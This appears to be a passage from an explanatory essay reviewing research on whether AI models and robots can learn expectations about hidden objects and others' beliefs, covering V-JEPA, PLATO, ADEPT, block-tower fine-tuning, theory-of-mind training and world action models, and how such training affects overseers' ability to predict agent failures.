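People tend to report what surprises them. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times and 100 of those failures surprise the overseer. If people report one in ten of the surprising failures and one in a hundred of the others, they will file 10 reports of surprising failures and 9 of ordinary ones. More than half of the reports will describe a surprise, although only a tenth of the failures were surprising. Reports collected this way could not show that agents are hard to predict, however many there were.

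Database searches also miss relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 required a new category, so their list of failure types is more trustworthy than their counts.

Causes are even harder to determine from such records. The two databases do not record how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input or whether there was a checkpoint. Waymo's filings give more detail, including dates, software versions and a description of the fix, but even they do not always show whether a car failed to recognize a construction zone or recognized it and drove in anyway. Waymo could test this by replaying the scene in simulation with unmistakable cones, and could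 rule out a recognition failure if the car still drove between them.

Overseers could gather better evidence about surprise by writing down the chance of success and the most likely way to fail before each job, including the hundreds of uneventful jobs that never reach a database. They could then compare their Brier scores on two groups of jobs of similar difficulty: those that depend on hidden objects or on what other people know, and those that don't.

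## Whether training can give models these priors

If an agent loses track of hidden objects, an overseer who knows this can plan around the gap, but the agent's developers may prefer to train it away. Suppose they show a kitchen robot thousands of scenes in which someone shuts a ladle in a drawer, and reward it for opening the drawer until it always does. The robot may have learned that hidden objects still exist, or only that ladles are in drawers.

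A robust prior would help a robot find a whisk behind a curtain, in a kitchen it has never seen, while its camera is moving. It would remain after the robot was trained for another job, such as folding laundry. It would also guide the robot's actions, so that a robot that said the whisk was in the drawer would go to the drawer.

Training that falls short of this could leave the overseer worse off. Before the training, the robot failed at every drawer, so its overseer knew to check. Now that it succeeds at drawers, the overseer has some reason to trust it with curtains, where it may still fail.

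### Learning from ordinary video

Training on ordinary video requires no labels or robot. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA had learned expectations about objects this way.

V-JEPA trains on videos with large parts hidden and learns to predict what is missing. Models such as VideoMAEv2 do this by reconstructing the missing pixels. In a video of a ball rolling across a carpet, most of those pixels show carpet, so much of the training goes toward reproducing its fibers. V-JEPA instead uses a predictor to estimate the list of numbers that its encoder would produce for the missing part. The encoder and predictor learn together, which encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable, such as where the ball is heading, and to drop details such as the fibers.

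V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, another test based on infant research. It was the only model in the comparison that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. Untrained networks are a useful baseline because accidental cues in the videos can raise their scores above 50 percent. For example, untrained networks scored 58 percent on GRASP's test of whether objects need support.

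A smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos scored 86 percent on object permanence in IntPhys, 71 percent in GRASP and 72 percent in InfLevel. But Garrido and colleagues found no reliable gain over untrained networks on solidity or collisions. They suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to handle objects to learn how they interact.

The researchers also cut the tutorial collection to 128 hours of video, which they describe as a week, and accuracy stayed above 70 percent on every property in IntPhys. They kept the total viewing time at the equivalent of 30 years, so the model watched each hour about 2,000 times. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on short clips of simple motions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

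Garrido and colleagues credit V-JEPA's success to prediction in an internal representation. Changing which parts of the video were hidden made little difference, and even a model with 115 million parameters scored over 85 percent. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also trained on different videos, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of what they predict. The researchers also reported the context length that gave the best score for each model and property.

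"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" concludes that engineers do not have to build in core knowledge. The result supports this for object permanence in simple scenes, since nobody gave V-JEPA a concept of an object. It is weaker evidence about how infants acquire such expectations, because V-JEPA was trained on the same week of tutorial videos 2,000 times, which is unlike any baby's experience. Babies also notice by two and a half months when one solid object seems to pass through another, and V-JEPA did not reliably learn to detect this.

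### Learning from a child's point of view

Video that resembles what infants see might work better than tutorials. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The researchers then compared several models on IntPhys 2, the test with realistic scenes and moving cameras.

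| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | A large mixture, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| People | — | 96% |

The tutorial model is the one Garrido and colleagues trained on a week of video. Its predictions were good enough for simple animated scenes but not for realistic ones. More video did not solve the problem, since V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 3,600 times as much video as the head-camera model and scored only two points higher.

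All the models scored too close to chance for the test to show which kind of video is best. The test also does not rule out learning from experience like a child's, because a child awake for 12 hours a day sees 472 hours of the world in less than six weeks. Su and colleagues point out that the recordings also leave out the child's own movements. A child who turns away from a toy knows why it left view, but a model given only the video has to infer whether the toy or the camera moved. Recordings that include motion data might therefore help models handle the moving cameras in IntPhys 2.

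### Building in objects

Engineers can also build part of these priors into a model. Two systems did this in different ways, and both passed tests that similar models without object representations mostly failed.

| System | Fixed by design | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| PLATO | Which pixels belong to which object, and which object is which from frame to frame | How to summarize each object, and how objects move and affect one another |
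| ADEPT | A physics engine, and a format that describes each object by its rough shape, size, position and motion | How to find objects in an image and fill in their descriptions |

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a model built at DeepMind. PLATO turns each object in a frame into a code of 16 numbers, then predicts every object's code in the next frame from the earlier codes of all the objects. The paper compares PLATO with "flat" models that were otherwise similar but used a single code for the whole scene.

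A model could not succeed on the tests by spotting a single odd frame or a sudden jump between frames. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing possible ones together at a shared frame, so both kinds contained exactly the same frames and the same pairs of neighboring frames.

PLATO was right on 89 percent of comparisons for continuity, 73 percent for inertia, 72 percent for solidity, 68 percent for object permanence and 66 percent for objects keeping their shape. The better flat model used a code of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object codes. It scored about 70 percent on continuity and inertia but was at chance on the other three.

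PLATO learned this from only 50,000 short videos, totaling 28 hours. It also did well on another team's test without further training, even though the test included unfamiliar shapes, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a version of the rotating drawbridge from infant research. PLATO got 77 percent of comparisons right when a ball seemed to pass through a wall, and 79 to 97 percent when the drawbridge swung through an object.

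Building objects into a model seems to help most with unfamiliar events. In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between PLATO and the flat models when the training videos resembled the tests. An untrained PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events, so giving a model the objects' locations is not enough by itself.

PLATO's main limitation is that the simulator gives it a perfect outline of every object. A robot in a real kitchen would have to find the outlines itself. Piloto and colleagues suggest adding methods that learn to do this from video, but did not test PLATO with them.

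ADEPT has to find objects for itself but does not have to learn physics. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, describe how it works:

1. A neural network finds the objects in a frame and describes each one roughly, as an ellipsoid or a thin screen.
2. ADEPT keeps many guesses about the scene at once, including guesses about objects that are out of view.
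3. A physics engine moves every guess forward in time, with some randomness and a small chance that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason.
4. ADEPT gives more weight to the guesses that best fit the next frame.
5. Its surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it had given to what it now sees. An event with a probability of 0.5 produces a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 produces 6.9.

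In eight scenarios, most of them from infant research, ADEPT was right on 79 percent of comparisons on average, while the best of three ordinary neural networks was right on 63 percent. Smith and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate how surprising some of the videos were, and ADEPT came close to human accuracy in six of the eight scenarios.

ADEPT's mistakes show that a built-in prior doesn't always have an effect. In one video, a screen swung straight through an object, but ADEPT misestimated the angle, inferred that the object was still underneath, and registered no surprise. In another, it detected that an object had ended up on the far side of a wall, but because the distance was small, it treated this as measurement error and kept representing the object on the near side. A robot built like ADEPT could assume that walls are solid and still misinterpret what happened in front of it.

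### Training on block towers

Developers usually take a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of what they want. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL models in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*. The models judged whether a simulated tower of blocks would fall and, in a second task, whether removing the red block from a pyramid would make any other blocks fall.

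Before training, the models were roughly at chance. After 10,000 examples of towers with two to four blocks, they were right on 68 to 83 percent of new towers of those sizes, compared with 62 to 71 percent for people. They also improved on towers of five to seven blocks, though less.

The gains did not carry over well to photographs of real towers. The larger model beat chance only on photographed towers of four blocks, although it had trained on simulated towers with the same numbers of blocks as those in the photographs. Training on towers also did not help with pyramids, or vice versa. This is surprising because predicting what happens when someone removes a block from a pyramid requires judging whether the remaining blocks are stable, as in the tower task. A model trained on both tasks did well at both and was more reliable on the photographs, so the models were capable of more than they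 had learned from training on one task.

One possible reason is that the models only looked at towers and never built any. The same team tested this in a follow-up, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-VL-8B moved a block and was rewarded according to the result. A move that left a stable tower earned 20*e*^(−*d*²) points, where *d* is the distance from the ideal position, so a perfect move earned 20 points and a move that was off by one unit earned about 7. Another copy of the model learned from examples of correct moves.

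Both copies became nearly perfect at centering a block on top of a tower, but then scored about zero out of 20 at moving a block on the floor to the same central position. Training by trial and error had no clear advantage. After training to judge simulated towers, both kinds of model judged about 60 percent of real photographs correctly, below the human average.

In a related experiment, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing a third. The model learned this task well but could not do the version with a single picture, even though the goal and the blocks were the same.

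The training may still have taught the models something that these scores don't reflect. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could not judge stability after learning to center blocks, but it then learned to judge stability faster than a copy without that training. The information needed for both tasks was present in the models' internal activity before any fine-tuning, though Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that a few pixels in the middle of each picture reveal the answer.

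Experiments on the older model also give some evidence about whether a learned skill survives later training. After reinforcement learning on one task and then another, the model could still do both. When it learned from examples instead, it quickly got worse at the first task while training on the second, unless the researchers mixed the two sets of examples. These results come from one small model and two tasks, so they only hint that the training method affects whether a skill lasts.

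### Training on stories about beliefs

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to theory of mind, with similar results. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on combinations of three question sets. Hi-ToM has stories in which people move objects between rooms, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories that a program generates to be difficult for models. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format.

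The table compares the untrained model, which reasoned step by step before answering, with copies that were each trained on one set of stories. OpenToM is a fourth set, which none of the copies trained on.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
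| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

Each copy improved greatly on the set it was trained on and did slightly or much worse on the other two. No copy improved by more than a point on OpenToM, and training on all three sets together did not help there either. The copies that had mastered FANToM's yes-or-no questions got no better at listing which characters knew something, even though both tasks used the same conversations.

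*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports better results. A model of the same size scored 84.5 percent on Hi-ToM, compared with GPT-4o's 69 percent, and also improved on ExploreToM and another benchmark, ToMi. Its training questions had at most three levels of belief, but it could also answer questions with four, such as where Carla thinks Dan thinks Ben thinks Anna will look.

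Real understanding would produce this kind of transfer, but the model may instead have found a pattern in Hi-ToM's stories, which all come from templates. A model with only half a billion parameters also reached 86 percent on the four-level questions, which people find extremely hard, and it may have found a pattern too. Sarangi and Salam's results support this explanation. Someone who was keeping track of beliefs should find four levels harder than one, but after training on one to three levels, their model got 73 percent of the one-level questions right and 94 percent of the four-level ones.

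All these models were small, and a much larger one might learn something more general from the same stories. GPT-5's success at controlling what hotel guests believe shows that some large models can act on beliefs, though it doesn't show what training produced that ability.

### World models for robots

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models usually start from a multimodal model trained mostly on still images and text. World action models start from a video generator instead, and learn to predict both the robot's movements and what its cameras will show next.

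They are one kind of world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reserves that term for models whose predictions help a robot with tasks such as planning and control, which excludes models that only generate plausible video.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) presents DreamZero, a world action model from NVIDIA. On real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new places as the best vision-language-action models. Just 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by over 42 percent. After further training on specific tasks, it kept a smaller advantage of 10 percent in new places.

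DreamZero and its rivals differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show that predicting the future helped. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, ran a more controlled test in September. They trained two versions of a world action model on the same data. Both learned to predict video, but only one could use its representation of the future when choosing movements. The table shows how often each completed tasks with a simulated robot arm.

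| Situation | Uses the predicted future | Does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and scenes | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Familiar tasks in changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Familiar tasks after only 10 demonstrations each | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks after watching video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The two versions barely differed in familiar scenes, so ordinary testing would have missed the benefit. The gap was largest in the last row, where both versions had watched the new tasks but only the one that used its predictions while acting could make much use of what it had seen.

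A model can cope with change without predicting the future. In the changed scenes, π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded 84.4 percent of the time. Zhou, Ni and colleagues' own improved model, Simple-WAM, reached 79.5 percent without such data. But when the camera's viewpoint changed, Simple-WAM succeeded only 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for π0.5.

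*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of adding world modeling to a robot model and found that all four improved its success in both familiar and changed scenes, with especially large gains on long tasks. According to *Action Images* (2026), however, a model can generate a plausible video of the future and still fail to decide how to act in an unfamiliar place. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) found that training a video model to produce actions can make it substantially worse at handling new situations, so this training can damage the priors the model was chosen for.

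None of these robot tests isolates an expectation the way infant experiments do. A robot that copes with new lighting and a rearranged table might still lose track of a ladle in a drawer.

### How far the gains carry over

| Approach | What improved | Where the gain carried over | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | Detecting impossible events | Simple test scenes unlike the training videos | Solidity, and realistic scenes with moving cameras |
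| Built-in objects | Detecting impossible events | New shapes and movements | PLATO needs perfect outlines, and ADEPT can misread a scene |
| Training on block towers | Judging and moving blocks | Taller towers and, to a small extent, photographs | Other tasks with similar blocks |
| Reinforcement learning on belief stories | The type of question in the training data | More levels of belief in the same kind of story | Other stories and other question formats |
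| World models for robots | Completing tasks | Changed scenes, and new tasks after video of them | New tasks without video, and new camera angles |

The most successful approaches gave the model structure or experience that applied to many situations, such as a way to represent scenes as separate objects or training on large amounts of video. Training on a narrow task mostly produced skill at that task. But the tests differ too much to rank the approaches. The simple animations used to test PLATO are far easier to interpret than the scenes in IntPhys 2, and nobody has given PLATO and a robot the same test.

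### Whether trained models are easier for people to predict

None of these studies had people forecast a model's behavior before and after training, but some of their measurements suggest how training might change what people can predict.

In the 2025 experiments with towers, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained a model on people's answers instead of the correct ones. They measured its agreement with individual people using Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of towers on which two judges agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how accurate each is. Two judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of towers. If they agree on 69 percent, kappa is about 0.35.

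Training on people's answers raised kappa from 0.17 to 0.35 on simulated towers and from 0.10 to 0.31 on photographs, and made the model only slightly less accurate. It made no difference on pyramids. For judges with the accuracy in the example, a kappa of 0.17 means agreeing on 60 percent of towers. An overseer who assumed that the model would judge simulated towers as they do would therefore be wrong about four times in ten before this training and about three times in ten after it. The experiment did not test whether people make that assumption.

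Training can also make a model harder to predict, at least for a while. Suppose an overseer knows exactly how often Sarangi and Salam's untrained model answers Hi-ToM questions correctly: 66, 48, 29 and 34 percent of the time for questions with one to four levels. If there are equal numbers of each, forecasts based on these rates have a Brier score of 0.23. After the model is trained on one to three levels, its success rates rise to 73, 78, 87 and 94 percent. If the overseer keeps the old forecasts, the score worsens to 0.33, even though the model is much more accurate. Once the overseer learns the new rates, the score improves to 0.14. Overseers therefore need new records of where an agent fails whenever an update gives it a new skill.

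World action models can help in a different way because some of them produce a video of what they predict will happen. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero's movements closely follow its video, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. An overseer who watched the video first might notice that the robot was about to tip the pot, without knowing anything about the model's priors. But DreamZero chooses new movements about seven times a second, too fast for anyone to check each one, so the harness would have to pause the robot before risky steps.

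Making world action models faster may leave the overseer with no video to watch. These models normally turn random noise into a clear picture of the future over several steps. Zhou, Ni and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit to the robot comes from the first step, when the picture is still pure noise. Simple-WAM therefore stops there and never produces a video. It is almost four times as fast as the version that produces the full video and, in most of their tests, more successful.
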